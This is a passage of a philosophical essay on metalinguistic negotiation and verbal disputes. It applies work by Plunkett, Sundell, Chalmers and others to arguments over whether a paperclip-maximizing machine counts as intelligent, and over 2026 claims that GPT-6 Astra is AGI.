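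A word's role explains why people care about its meaning, but not which meaning is better. Plunkett and Sundell argue that the facts sometimes help to decide that. In a biology classroom, a plant biologist says that a tomato is a fruit, and a chef says that it isn't. The chef's definition suits cooking, but the biologist's is better for the classroom because it groups together things that belong together in nature. Both speakers say something true in their own sense of "fruit", but the chef can be wrong about which sense to use in the classroom. Readers who doubt that nature has objective groupings can still accept the general analysis, though they would need another reason to prefer the biologist's definition.

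Chalmers's paraphrase test seems to be a problem for this view, since the speakers might find nothing left to argue about once they restated their claims without the disputed word. Plunkett and Sundell reply that this depends on whether the use of the word affects anything important, and on whether the speakers realize it. Oscar and Callie, for example, could stop using "spicy" and would still have to decide whether to add more chili.

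Speakers may also have a tactical reason to refuse the paraphrase. People in a philosophy seminar lose nothing by replacing "athlete" with two new terms, because they mainly want to understand what is at issue. On the radio or at a political rally, speakers want to influence listeners who already have feelings about words such as "athlete" and "freedom". A speaker who agreed to say "human competitor" instead of "athlete" could no longer draw on those feelings.

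The immediate topic of the argument about Secretariat is how to use the word "athlete", even if the speakers on the radio care about the word because they disagree about how much respect and praise horses deserve. Plunkett and Sundell defend this view by comparing the case with an argument between a couple, Martha and George, about whether Subarus are good cars. Martha and George argue because they have to decide which car to buy, but the topic of their argument is the merits of Subarus.

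Plunkett and Sundell don't seem to keep to this distinction when they discuss torture. They write that a speaker who uses "torture" in a way that excludes waterboarding communicates that waterboarding is, in the relevant sense, unproblematic. But someone could think waterboarding is a serious wrong and still want to reserve "torture" for something worse. Many people who deny that it is torture probably want to excuse it, but this is a guess about their motives and doesn't follow from how they use the word.

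### How these disputes differ from one another

Ten years later, in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell described four ways such disputes can vary, starting with the speakers' motives. In a new version of the chili case, two people who are opening a restaurant discuss whether to call their chili "spicy" on the menu. They both want the business to succeed and expect to agree, while the speakers on the radio may have no hope of agreeing. Other people argue about whether a hot dog is a sandwich for fun, or use a word to intimidate someone, as the hero of the film *Crocodile Dundee* does when he tells a man with a blade that it isn't a knife and pulls out a much larger one.

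The philosopher Matthew Shields has criticized Plunkett and Sundell for assuming that people who argue about "torture" are acting in good faith. Plunkett and Sundell reply that they never assumed this, and that their account allows for speakers who don't believe what they say or who exploit a power advantage. Ordinary negotiations can also be one-sided or dishonest. The word "negotiation" is only a label, and the speakers need not be trying to agree.

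The intended audience varies too. The restaurant owners are talking only to each other, at least until they print the menu, while the speakers on the radio may care much more about the listeners than about their opponent. In another example, two linguists can't agree on a name for their paper's main argument. One suggests calling it "the awesome argument" for the time being, and both know that no reader will see the phrase.

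Speakers also differ in how widely they want others to adopt their usage, which Plunkett and Sundell call the scope of their claim. An estate agent and a young couple may work out what "walkable" should mean for the couple's house search, without expecting anyone else to use it that way. Two city planners have to decide whether a grassy patch behind a dumpster is "usable open space", because a proposed development needs the patch to meet a legal requirement. They expect their decision to guide similar cases in their city, but not elsewhere. Two political theorists who argue about what "democracy" requires may hope to change how other theorists, and perhaps the public, use the word.

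The fourth difference is the kind of norm the speakers rely on. One speaker may mean that people morally ought to use a word in a certain way, while another means only that a certain usage would best advance knowledge. If both are trying to work out how people should use the word all things considered, they can still disagree about how much morality matters. But if each is making only the narrower claim, both may be right, and the exchange may express no disagreement. Plunkett and Sundell leave open whether speakers ever use a word just to convey that a usage of it is good or virtuous, without implying that anyone should adopt it.

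### Stevenson's persuasive definitions

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described something similar in 1938. He thought that many words have both a descriptive and an emotive meaning. In a persuasive definition, a speaker tries to redirect people's attitudes by changing a familiar word's descriptive meaning while leaving its emotive meaning largely intact. CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells Stevenson's example, in which two people discuss a mutual friend. One says the friend lacks culture because his education is poor and he makes few literary references. The other replies that he is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has a deeper culture than many better-educated people. The second speaker changes what "culture" describes but keeps the word's admiring sense.

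Plunkett and Sundell think Stevenson had an important insight, but unlike him, they don't assume that emotive meaning is part of what moral and evaluative words mean. Stevenson also had a specific view about which part of a word's meaning speakers try to change, whereas they think speakers may try to change many aspects of it. Oscar and Callie, for example, are arguing only about a threshold, and neither has to think that being spicy is a good thing.

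Some persuasive definitions deserve their bad reputation. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, quotes an Aldous Huxley character who mocks the brewers' idea of "true temperance", a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner. But Aberdein thinks others are legitimate, such as Gandhi's definition of victory as an outcome in which the defeated do not hate the victor. He accepts a persuasive definition if the speaker makes it clear that the definition depends on a particular theory and gives some reason to accept it.

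When Yudkowsky complains about philosophers who contrive definitions of intelligence to exclude paperclip maximizers, he comes close to accusing them of persuasive definition. His complaint applies best to someone who changes the definition without saying why. Sternberg and Geudens both explain why they want a broader meaning, so by Aberdein's standard they may be wrong but are not cheating. Bostrom also meets this standard, since he states his definition and its purpose.

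The CNRS entry makes another point that helps the critics of orthogonality. Stevenson accuses only the second speaker of using a persuasive definition, but the first also relies on a definition of "culture", a traditional one that sounds like plain fact. Plunkett and Sundell's account avoids this bias by treating both speakers as recommending a usage. If A's sense of "intelligence" is the usual one among AI researchers, that may be a good reason to keep it, but A still has to say why that usage should prevail.

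### The paperclip exchange and the Secretariat case

The exchange between A and B about the paperclip maximizer can be set beside the one on sports radio:

| | Secretariat | The paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker | "Secretariat is an athlete." | A: "A machine that turns the world into paperclips could be superintelligent." |
| Second speaker | "No, Secretariat is not an athlete." | B: "No, nothing that pursues so stupid a goal is intelligent." |
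| Facts that both accept | The horse's speed, strength and victories | What the machine can and will do, and how likely somebody is to build it |
| First speaker's concept | Includes some non-human animals | Skill at reaching goals, whatever they are |
| Second speaker's concept | Includes only humans | Skill at reaching goals and good judgement about which goals to have |
| Literal claims | Both true, each in the speaker's own sense | Both true, each in the speaker's own sense |
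| Immediate topic | Whether "athlete" should apply to horses | Whether "intelligent" should apply to such a machine |
| Possible motive | A view about whether horses deserve this kind of praise | A view about whether to fear such a machine, or whether it deserves any praise |

The match depends on assuming that A and B agree about the machine. Otherwise, they might disagree about the facts as well as the word. Plunkett and Sundell think that a single exchange often expresses several disagreements.

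Unlike being an athlete, being intelligent is a matter of degree, as being spicy is. But A and B disagree about what the scale should measure rather than where to set a threshold, since the machine's skill would exceed any threshold that either of them would set. Plunkett and Sundell describe a dispute of this kind about the word "rich". Two people could agree that being rich is a matter of degree, while one wants the scale to measure money and the other wants it to measure emotional fulfilment. Like the speakers on the radio, they would be arguing about the word's standing meaning.

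The role of "intelligent" is also harder to identify than that of "athlete", because the word can serve as a compliment or a warning. A and B might even share the motive of getting the public to take the danger seriously, but A might expect "superintelligent" to alarm people while B expects it to impress them. They would still disagree about how to use the word, just as Martha and George could both want a reliable car and still argue about Subarus.

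Whether A and B disagree in this way also depends on the scope of their claims and the norms behind them. A might want the goal-neutral sense only in research on AI risk. B might worry only about public discussion, where calling the machine intelligent could encourage people to trust its judgement. In that case each could accept the other's proposal. B could accept the definition in Bostrom's paper and still object to a newspaper headline that called the paperclip maximizer superintelligent.

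## How to tell whether a dispute about machine intelligence concerns facts or words

B's remark that nothing with so stupid a goal is intelligent could be a prediction about machines or an objection to how the word "intelligent" is being used. To find out which, Chalmers suggests that the speakers stop using the word and see whether they still disagree.

### Taking the word away

Replacing the disputed word with each speaker's definition works only if the speakers have definitions, and often they don't. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, while listing the lungs and warm blood that distinguish it from other fish. He and the biologist Linnaeus may differ only about the word "fish", even if neither has a clear definition of it.

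Chalmers proposes the method of elimination. The speakers stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original argument. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a closely related dispute that is real. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was wholly verbal, apart from one special case.

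People who argue about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But if people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet give up the word "planet", they may have nothing left to disagree about.

Chalmers's rough test for whether a disagreement left over after setting the disputed word aside counts is whether agreeing on it, one way or the other, would bring agreement on the original sentence. He excludes leftover disagreements that would do this only by settling how to use the word. For example, two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet might also disagree about whether astronomers should use their terms in whatever way is most useful for science. Agreeing on that could end the argument, but only by settling what to call a planet.

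Chalmers calls his version of the method for arguments about what something is the "subscript gambit". Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They stop using the word "freedom" and call these two abilities freedom-1 and freedom-2. They may still disagree about whether people need freedom-2 to be morally responsible. Or they may agree that freedom-1 brings a weak kind of responsibility and that freedom-2 would be more valuable, in which case they were probably arguing only about the word. Whether the dispute is only about the word can differ from one pair of philosophers to the next.

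The special case arises when speakers have no other words for what they disagree about. If a language had only one moral term, "good", people who gave it up could no longer state their moral disagreements, but they would still have them. Chalmers thinks this rarely happens in English, and only with words for especially basic concepts. "Ought" is a candidate, but "intelligent" doesn't seem to be one of these words, since people can talk about skill, foresight and planning instead.

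### The paperclip exchange without "intelligent"

Chalmers suggests dropping undisputed synonyms and related words as well as the disputed term, so A and B also have to give up "superintelligent", "clever" and B's "stupid". B's complaint then becomes something like "That goal is worthless," and A agrees.

Replacing the word with two subscripted terms gives the same result. If intelligence-1 is A's goal-neutral sense and intelligence-2 is B's goal-laden sense, A and B agree that the machine has the first and lacks the second. They can also agree that intelligence-1 makes the machine dangerous, and that nobody should let it decide what is worth doing while it lacks intelligence-2.

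A and B might still disagree about what the machine has reason to do. B may think that it has a reason to stop making paperclips, whether or not it cares about anything else. A may think that an agent has reason to do only what serves its own goals. This disagreement is about reasons rather than about a word, but no observation of the machine would settle it, since A and B already agree about everything the machine will do.

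One can apply Chalmers's check to see whether the disagreement about reasons was part of the original argument. Suppose B persuades A that the machine has a reason to stop. A might withdraw the claim that it is intelligent. But A might instead answer that the machine is superbly intelligent and is ignoring a good reason. Bostrom could give this answer, because his thesis allows for objective moral facts that an intelligent agent fails to grasp. If A answers this way, the disagreement about reasons was real, but settling it would not have settled the argument over "intelligent".

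People can therefore still disagree, without using the word "intelligent", about which goals capable systems will have and about what rationality or morality requires. They cannot state a disagreement about how people should use the word without mentioning it, and only this kind of disagreement makes an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation.

After a video described a powerful AI that cared only about collecting stamps, some viewers objected that the device was stupid. They said that it "didn't count" unless it had complex goals or could choose its own. They may have expected it to be bad at collecting stamps, or they may only have meant that they would not call it intelligent. Asking them how many stamps it would collect would help to show which they meant.

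### Arguments from the orthogonality debate

Belrose (2024), in *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom*, introduced a recorded conversation about the orthogonality thesis with the social psychologist and philosopher Lance Bush, and commenters argued about the thesis at length. One defender wrote that a superintelligence with arbitrary goals is obviously possible, and that the thesis is supposed to be obvious. The defender also found it pretty obvious that Yudkowsky's strong form is true, which says that such a machine need not be twisted or defective. The critics' side called the strong form obviously false. In their view, knowledge and skills are not neutral between goals, and some goals are much harder to give an AI because the relevant training data is harder to find.

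This apparent contradiction shrank once the two sides explained what they meant. The defender agreed that, with current technology, developers may find it hard to make an AI pursue some goals as competently as others. But the defender's claim was about whether an AI tries to pursue a goal at all, not how well it does so. The defender then saw little point in continuing the dispute.

A factual question remained about how much a system's abilities depend on data. Another commenter pointed out that the game-playing program AlphaZero learned without any training data, using only computing power, an algorithm and a simulation of the game. Chalmers would call this kind of argument partly verbal, because it arises from differences over both words and facts.

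The term "orthogonality thesis" caused as much trouble as "intelligence". People in the discussion used it, or accused others of using it, for at least three claims: that intelligent agents with terrible goals are possible, that building them would pose no special difficulty, and that developers are likely to build them. The defender conceded that people often quote the thesis as if it were stronger than it is. Subscripts would help here too, because someone can accept the claim about possibility and reject the one about likelihood.

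Belrose accused Bostrom of treating a possible outcome as a probable one in *Superintelligence*. The defender replied that Bostrom makes a separate claim, that a machine with a simple goal is technically easier to build, though the defender rejects that claim as well. Their remaining disagreement is about what the book says, so they could make progress by rereading the relevant chapters.

Belrose also said that the definitions of "intelligence" and "goal" needed to make the thesis trivially true are "bad, unhelpful definitions". Chalmers distinguishes explicitly verbal disputes, in which people openly disagree about a word, from implicitly verbal ones, in which they seem to be disagreeing about something else. Belrose's remark is explicitly verbal. But Belrose then concluded that the thesis is false, and that it would be trivial even if it were true. Calling it false on these grounds requires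 the senses of "intelligence" and "goal" that Belrose prefers, while the defender, who calls it obvious, uses the other senses. This part of the argument fits Plunkett and Sundell's description of a metalinguistic negotiation well.

The choice of definition still depends partly on the facts. If AI systems acquire their skills and goals together, from the same data, a definition of intelligence that separates skills from goals may be a poor way to describe them. A defender of the definition could answer that the distinction is still useful for thinking about what might go wrong. The defender and the critic could agree completely about how training works and still disagree about the definition.

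*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* is an easier case because it separates the claims at the start. It accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist. It rejects the expectation that a system that can reflect on and improve itself will keep a crude goal it happened to acquire in training.

The main reason is competition. "Paperclip" is a human-scale idea, and the machine would have to keep translating it into new terms as its understanding of physics changed. Rivals that valued greater intelligence for its own sake would not have to do this. The author lists results that would count against this view, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets, or agents with rigid, narrow goals routinely beating agents that seek intelligence. Someone arguing only about a word could not easily write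 such a list.

A commenter objected that ants are very successful because they are well tuned to their surroundings. The commenter argued that if small programs could reproduce quickly using almost no resources, huge numbers of simple ones might outcompete very smart ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Both could make their points without the word "intelligence" by talking about planning or problem-solving. They disagree about a prediction, and there is not yet enough evidence to settle whether capable systems converge on certain goals.

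The wording is less careful in places. The author calls crude goals "dumb" and doesn't expect a "genuinely intelligent" system to turn the stars into paperclips. If this is a prediction, a machine that outcompeted its rivals and then did so would refute it. But someone could still defend the claim by saying that the machine was not *genuinely* intelligent. The author lists possible counterexamples, which suggests that the claim is meant as a prediction.

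Another online argument contains all three kinds of disagreement. A moral realist, someone who thinks there are objective moral truths, argued that a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realize that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would then change its goal. The realist was not certain, and gave the orthogonality thesis about even odds of being true.

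Parfit imagined a man who ignores future pain if it will fall on a Tuesday. One commenter agreed that this is crazy but denied that intelligence would cure him. The commenter distinguished procedural rationality, which means weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence, from substantive rationality, which means responding correctly to the reasons one has. The first corresponds roughly to intelligence and the second roughly to wisdom.

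The commenter and the realist would still make different predictions if they gave up the words "smart", "intelligent" and "rational". The commenter thinks that reasoning makes an agent's beliefs more coherent, and that an agent with the wrong starting point could become perfectly coherent without reaching the moral truth. The realist thinks that reasoning also lets people grasp new truths. A machine would have to discover mathematical facts to take over the world, and the realist expects it to discover moral facts in the same way.

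A different commenter saw nothing irrational in not caring about Tuesdays. This disagreement is about what rationality requires, and it could continue even if everyone made the same predictions about machines. The proposal to pair "intelligence" with procedural rationality concerns how to use the word. This matters because, as another commenter pointed out, the realist's case is circular if a sufficiently intelligent agent has to be rational in the substantive sense. Without the word, the realist has to explain why skill at planning and mathematics would lead to moral knowledge. The comparison with mathematics is meant to explain this, but it will not convince people who doubt that there are moral facts.

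### GPT-6 Astra and the word "AGI"

In September 2026 a more public argument broke out over whether an existing system was an artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said that people have their own definitions of AGI and that he thought Astra, or the model before or after it, would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

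Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). The same was largely true of Brockman. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man's statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

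Huang and OpenAI both had definitions of AGI available. In March the podcast host Lex Fridman asked Huang whether an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Huang answered that AGI in this sense already existed, and added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's September post did not mention this benchmark. OpenAI has published at least two definitions, which Information Age quotes. One requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the other requires them to be generally smarter than humans.

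Much of the evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore to find out the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two test set-ups. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the maximum effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% in the other, where it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It scored 99.9% in the second set-up at a slightly different effort setting.

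Two people who disagree about whether Astra is AGI can both accept all these numbers. They can also disagree about which set-up is fairer without using the term "AGI". ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up. It calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

The subscript gambit won't work on Huang's statement, because he gave no definition to attach a subscript to. The method of elimination still applies. Chalmers recommends it even for undisputed claims, to clarify what the speaker means. Huang could avoid the term "AGI" and say what Astra can do, and others could then agree or disagree.

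Some factual disagreement would survive. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. People can test that prediction whatever they mean by "AGI". But other differences come from the definitions:

| Proposed by | What AGI requires | Does Astra qualify? |
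|---|---|---|
| Fridman | The ability to build a $1 billion technology company | Nobody has shown that it can |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Depends partly on what counts as valuable work |
| ARC Prize | The ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | ARC Prize does not claim so |
| Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher | Ten varied tasks, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, with success at eight as strong evidence | No, according to an economist whom Roytburg interviewed |
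| Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google | A command of language that makes an open-ended range of tasks possible | Yes, but so did models several years ago |

The last of these comes from Musser, who also distinguishes breadth from level of ability, which people tend to conflate, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares mainly about breadth may therefore say that AGI arrived years ago, while someone who also requires a high level of ability may say it has not arrived yet. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, suggest that competing technical definitions of intelligence may be "answers to different questions posed in the same word".

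These definitions concern how well a system performs and over how wide a range, and none requires it to have worthwhile goals. ARC-AGI-3 does test what ARC Prize calls goal-setting, but this means working out from very little feedback what a game requires. A system could excel at this without considering whether the game is worth playing.

Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, comes closer to the orthogonality debate when she objects that OpenAI's charter favours economic productivity over things like ethical judgement and care. But her objection is about which abilities should count in the definition, and a machine could be good at ethical judgement without acting on it. Geudens would require a general intelligence to be able to re-examine its own goals. That would connect the two disputes, but none of the definitions in the table includes this requirement.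 A and B could therefore agree that Astra is AGI, or that it isn't, and still disagree about the paperclip maximizer.

### When nothing is left over

If A and B search carefully and find no disagreement that they can state without the word "intelligent", they have good evidence that they agree about the facts. The choice of word may still matter. Chalmers illustrates this with a Monty Python sketch in which a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. He and the person he paid may agree on exactly what each of them said, but whether he got what he paid for depends on what "argument" means.

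Chalmers's method cannot distinguish a pointless quarrel from a metalinguistic negotiation, because he deliberately sets aside any remaining disagreements about how people should use the word. Those are the disagreements that interest Plunkett and Sundell. The method would give the same result for the argument about Secretariat as for the argument about the squirrel, though the people arguing about Secretariat had more reason to care about the answer.

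Chalmers is usually inclined to set verbal disputes aside. If two philosophers agree about everything except which of two theories deserves the name "physicalism", he thinks it would be "fetishistic" to value the answer for its own sake. He would rather ask what we need a concept for and which candidate serves that purpose best. For "intelligence", this suggests using intelligence-1 to estimate what a machine could do to people, and intelligence-2 to decide whether to trust its choice of aims.

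This is good advice for people who can keep the subscripts, but newspaper readers and investors usually see only the word. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed, but told Information Age that the term is not so meaningless to OpenAI, which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

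## Whether the two sides really mean different things

The comparison between the paperclip exchange and the argument about Secretariat depends on A and B each saying something true in their own sense of "intelligent". If they mean the same thing by the word, they contradict each other, and one of them is wrong about the machine. Some philosophers think that people who argue like this usually mean the same thing by the word. Others accept that the word is at issue but doubt that this explains what the speakers disagree about.

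### If "intelligence" names something real

Externalism about meaning is the view that a word's meaning depends partly on the world or the speech community, not only on how a speaker applies it. The best-known argument for it is Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet with a liquid that behaves just like water but isn't H2O. Many people judge that this liquid is not water, and that it would not have been water in 1750 either, when nobody could have told the two apart. Someone who called it "water" then would have been mistaken without knowing it.

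If "intelligence" works like "water", A and B have different theories about the same thing. B thinks intelligence includes the ability to judge goals and A thinks it doesn't, and scientists might discover which of them is right.

Plunkett and Sundell first reply that their argument does not assume that the speakers mean different things. They argue that the speakers would still have a real disagreement even if they did. Externalists may explain that disagreement differently, but they can't defend externalism by claiming that it is the only possible explanation.

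Plunkett and Sundell also argue that externalists need metalinguistic negotiation to explain some disputes. Suppose a British and an American employee of a catering company are writing a menu, and both know that the burgers come with french fries. One says that the burgers come with chips, and the other says that they don't. Each knows how the other uses "chips", so they are arguing about which usage to follow. An externalist who insisted that both mean the same thing by "chips" would have to deny a well-known difference between British and American English. Plunkett and Sundell think it would be arbitrary to accept this analysis for "chips" but rule it out in advance for "athlete".

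The line may be less arbitrary than they suggest. British and American speakers each follow an established usage of "chips", while the two people on sports radio belong to one speech community and might both accept correction from it. Bostrom's use of "intelligence" is closer to the "chips" case, because a writer who stipulates a meaning creates something like a small dialect for the length of a paper. Even if psychologists discovered that real intelligence includes good judgement about goals, Bostrom's thesis would still be about instrumental reasoning.

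A and B have not stipulated a definition, so it matters more to them whether there is a real kind to discover. In psychology, the obvious candidate is general intelligence, or *g*. But *g* is a pattern in people's test scores, and it is unclear what it would mean for a very different kind of mind to have it. If "intelligence" did name *g*, A would have the better case, since the tests don't measure whether a person's goals are worth pursuing. Sternberg, however, denies that the word should stand for *g*.

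In computer science, Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence, but they built it from existing definitions, and its rankings depend on weights that somebody has to choose. By contrast, the discovery that water is H2O identified one structure underlying the samples people already called water.

Even a successful science can leave people with a choice between definitions. Rudolph (2023), in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation*, gives the example of the astronomers who redefined "planet" in 2006. They agreed that any scientifically respectable definition would have to exclude Pluto or admit many more planets. This ruled out the familiar list of nine but left both alternatives open.

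### Deferring to experts

Another form of externalism relies on experts to settle what a word refers to. People who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they defer to people who can. In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast (2017) doubts that this works for value terms. The supposed experts on "good" disagree about it most persistently, and nobody agrees on who the experts are. With "torture", the expert could be a lawyer, a moral philosopher or, absurdly, an experienced torturer.

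"Intelligence" does have experts to defer to, since psychologists and AI researchers study it. But they use several definitions, and A and B may not defer to the same people. *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement* (De Brabanter and Leclercq, 2023) describes verbal disputes between speakers who hold different views, perhaps unconsciously, about what gives a word its meaning. For example, A might defer to computer scientists, while B thinks that ordinary usage determines what the word means.

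If A and B defer to the same authority, they can settle the argument by consulting it. Rudolph imagines two people who disagree about whether Buffalo, New York, is in the Midwest. Both intend to follow the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the argument ends when one of them learns that the bureau's Midwest region doesn't include New York.

One could test whether B defers to psychologists by asking what B would say if they all agreed that intelligence has nothing to do with the choice of goals. If B would then give up the claim, B was deferring to them. Sternberg presumably would not give it up, since he thinks his profession has been measuring the wrong thing.

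Externalism would not necessarily end the argument over the word either. Suppose "intelligence" has one fixed meaning in English, and it is A's, so B's statement is literally false. *Negotiating "women"* (Knoll 2022), a paper on disputes over who counts as a woman, suggests that an externalist could still interpret a speaker in B's position as conveying both a true thought about a different concept and a view about how people should use the word. B could then be wrong about what "intelligent" means but right that people should change its meaning. Knoll admits that the relation between externalism and metalinguistic negotiation needs more work.

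### Speakers who deny that they are arguing about a word

Many people in the orthogonality debate would say they are arguing about minds, not a word. The philosopher Herman Cappelen objects that, on Plunkett and Sundell's account, these people are wrong about their own conversations. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021), Plunkett and Sundell grant that speakers may strongly resist the idea that their debate is about language.

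The usual reply is that speakers are not reliable judges of the source of their disputes. People can use a word fluently without being able to define it, so they may also fail to notice that someone else is using it differently.

Rudolph adds that some error is unavoidable when the two sides disagree about what kind of dispute they are having. In 2019, for example, the *New York Times Magazine* published the 1619 Project, a collection that put slavery at the centre of American history. Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote in it that protecting slavery was one of the colonists' primary reasons for declaring independence. Five historians demanded corrections, saying the errors were matters of "verifiable fact". The project's defenders treated the claim as a legitimate interpretation.

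Rudolph assumes that both sides agreed about what the various colonists thought. If so, they disagreed about how many colonists must share a motive before one can attribute it to "the colonists". One side called the dispute factual and the other interpretive, so they could not both be right about what kind of dispute it was.

This argument is more limited than Plunkett and Sundell's because it does not apply when both sides deny that they are arguing about language. But it fits some exchanges about orthogonality. The philosophers whom Yudkowsky accuses of contriving a definition would probably reply that they are describing what intelligence is.

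Rudolph revises the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's theory of conversation to explain how people can disagree when they accept the same facts. In Stalnaker's theory, people in a conversation share a set of possible worlds, which are the ways things might be given what they have agreed so far. Each statement they accept rules some of these worlds out. Suppose A and B agree so completely about the machine that only one world is left. Neither is trying to rule it out, so the theory cannot represent their disagreement.

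Rudolph replaces the worlds with pairs, each consisting of a world and an interpretation that gives words their meanings. A and B now start with two pairs, (*w*, goal-neutral) and (*w*, goal-laden). A's claim rules out the second and B's rules out the first. Accepting both would leave no pairs, so the claims conflict.

In this model, an interpretation stays open as long as one speaker leaves it open. Whoever says a dispute is about interpretation will therefore nearly always be right about that, even if their own interpretation is terrible. Rudolph imagines someone who calls broccoli a fruit and, on hearing that it has no seeds, rejects that way of categorizing fruits. The dispute is now about the word "fruit", even though this person has no apparent reason to depart from common usage and biology. The other person's only mistake was to think that the lack of seeds settled the matter.

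Rudolph also allows criticism of an interpretation on moral grounds, or because somebody adopted it in bad faith. Gordon Wood, one of the five historians, had reviewed a book that made a similar claim about the Revolution and had not objected to the claim, which raises questions about his motives. The magazine also had reasons to avoid a correction. A could test B's consistency in the same way, by asking whether a brilliant swindler is intelligent. If B says yes, B has to explain why bad goals disqualify a machine but not a person.

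Some speakers insist that a dispute is factual because they think it ought to be. Rudolph compares them to a parent who says "We don't jump on the bed in our house" while watching a child do it. When B says that nothing with such a stupid goal is intelligent, B may be suggesting that nobody should take A's usage seriously.

Cappelen also objects that people seem to disagree across languages. An English speaker who calls the machine "intelligent" seems to disagree with a Russian speaker who denies it in Russian, although they use different words. Plunkett and Sundell reply in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language* that speakers who negotiate over a word can also disagree about other things, and often care more about those than about the word. The English and Russian speakers could disagree about which concept people should use when they decide whether to trust a machine.

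### How far people's concepts differ

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to measure how many versions of a concept people express with a single word. They recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each one an animal or an American politician. Someone assigned "finch" saw 36 pairs of other animals and had to say, for instance, whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each pair appeared twice. People gave the same answer both times 88% of the time, so they were not guessing, but two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree.

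The researchers then sorted people into groups with similar answers, using a statistical method that favours a small number of groups unless the data support more. With samples of up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate how many versions they had missed, they used a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. They concluded that at least 10 to 30 versions exist even for common nouns. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", gave similar results.

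Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. They typically said about two-thirds, whether the true figure was near zero or near 80. This supports part of the reply to Cappelen by showing that people overestimate how far others share their concepts, but it does not show that they misjudge whether a particular argument is about a word.

The differences in the study may also be milder than the one between A and B. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still call the same birds finches. An externalist could say they mean the same thing by "finch" but have different beliefs about finches.

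In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues separated differences in people's concepts from uncertainty about borderline cases. They asked 253 people to adjust the features of cartoon faces to make them look as happy, sad or ambiguous as possible, and 684 others to rate the results. When the researchers combined the ratings into positive and negative emotion, raters disagreed most about the ambiguous faces. But ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the faces designed to look happy than for the ambiguous ones. People's judgements can therefore differ even when the example is clear. This matters for A and B because the paperclip maximizer is not a borderline case for either of them.

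Neither study tested the word "intelligence", though Marti and colleagues mention that psychologists dispute the term. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found great disagreement over abstract words such as "relationship", so people probably disagree over "intelligence" too. A direct test would be to describe to people a machine that plans brilliantly for a worthless goal, and ask them on two occasions whether it is intelligent. If each person gave the same answer both times but people disagreed with one another, that would be better evidence that they have different concepts.

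### Disputes about value that don't depend on a word

Marques (2017) argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about value. Her main target is Sundell's later, more ambitious suggestion that such negotiation could fully explain evaluative disputes about taste and beauty.

To show that it is not sufficient, she imagines an ignorant and sexist art critic who has always refused to praise a brilliant painter. The painter seduces him, and he finally writes that her painting is beautiful. His use of "beautiful" serves the interests of the people involved, but his reason for it has nothing to do with art. People could therefore negotiate over "beautiful" without considering aesthetic value.

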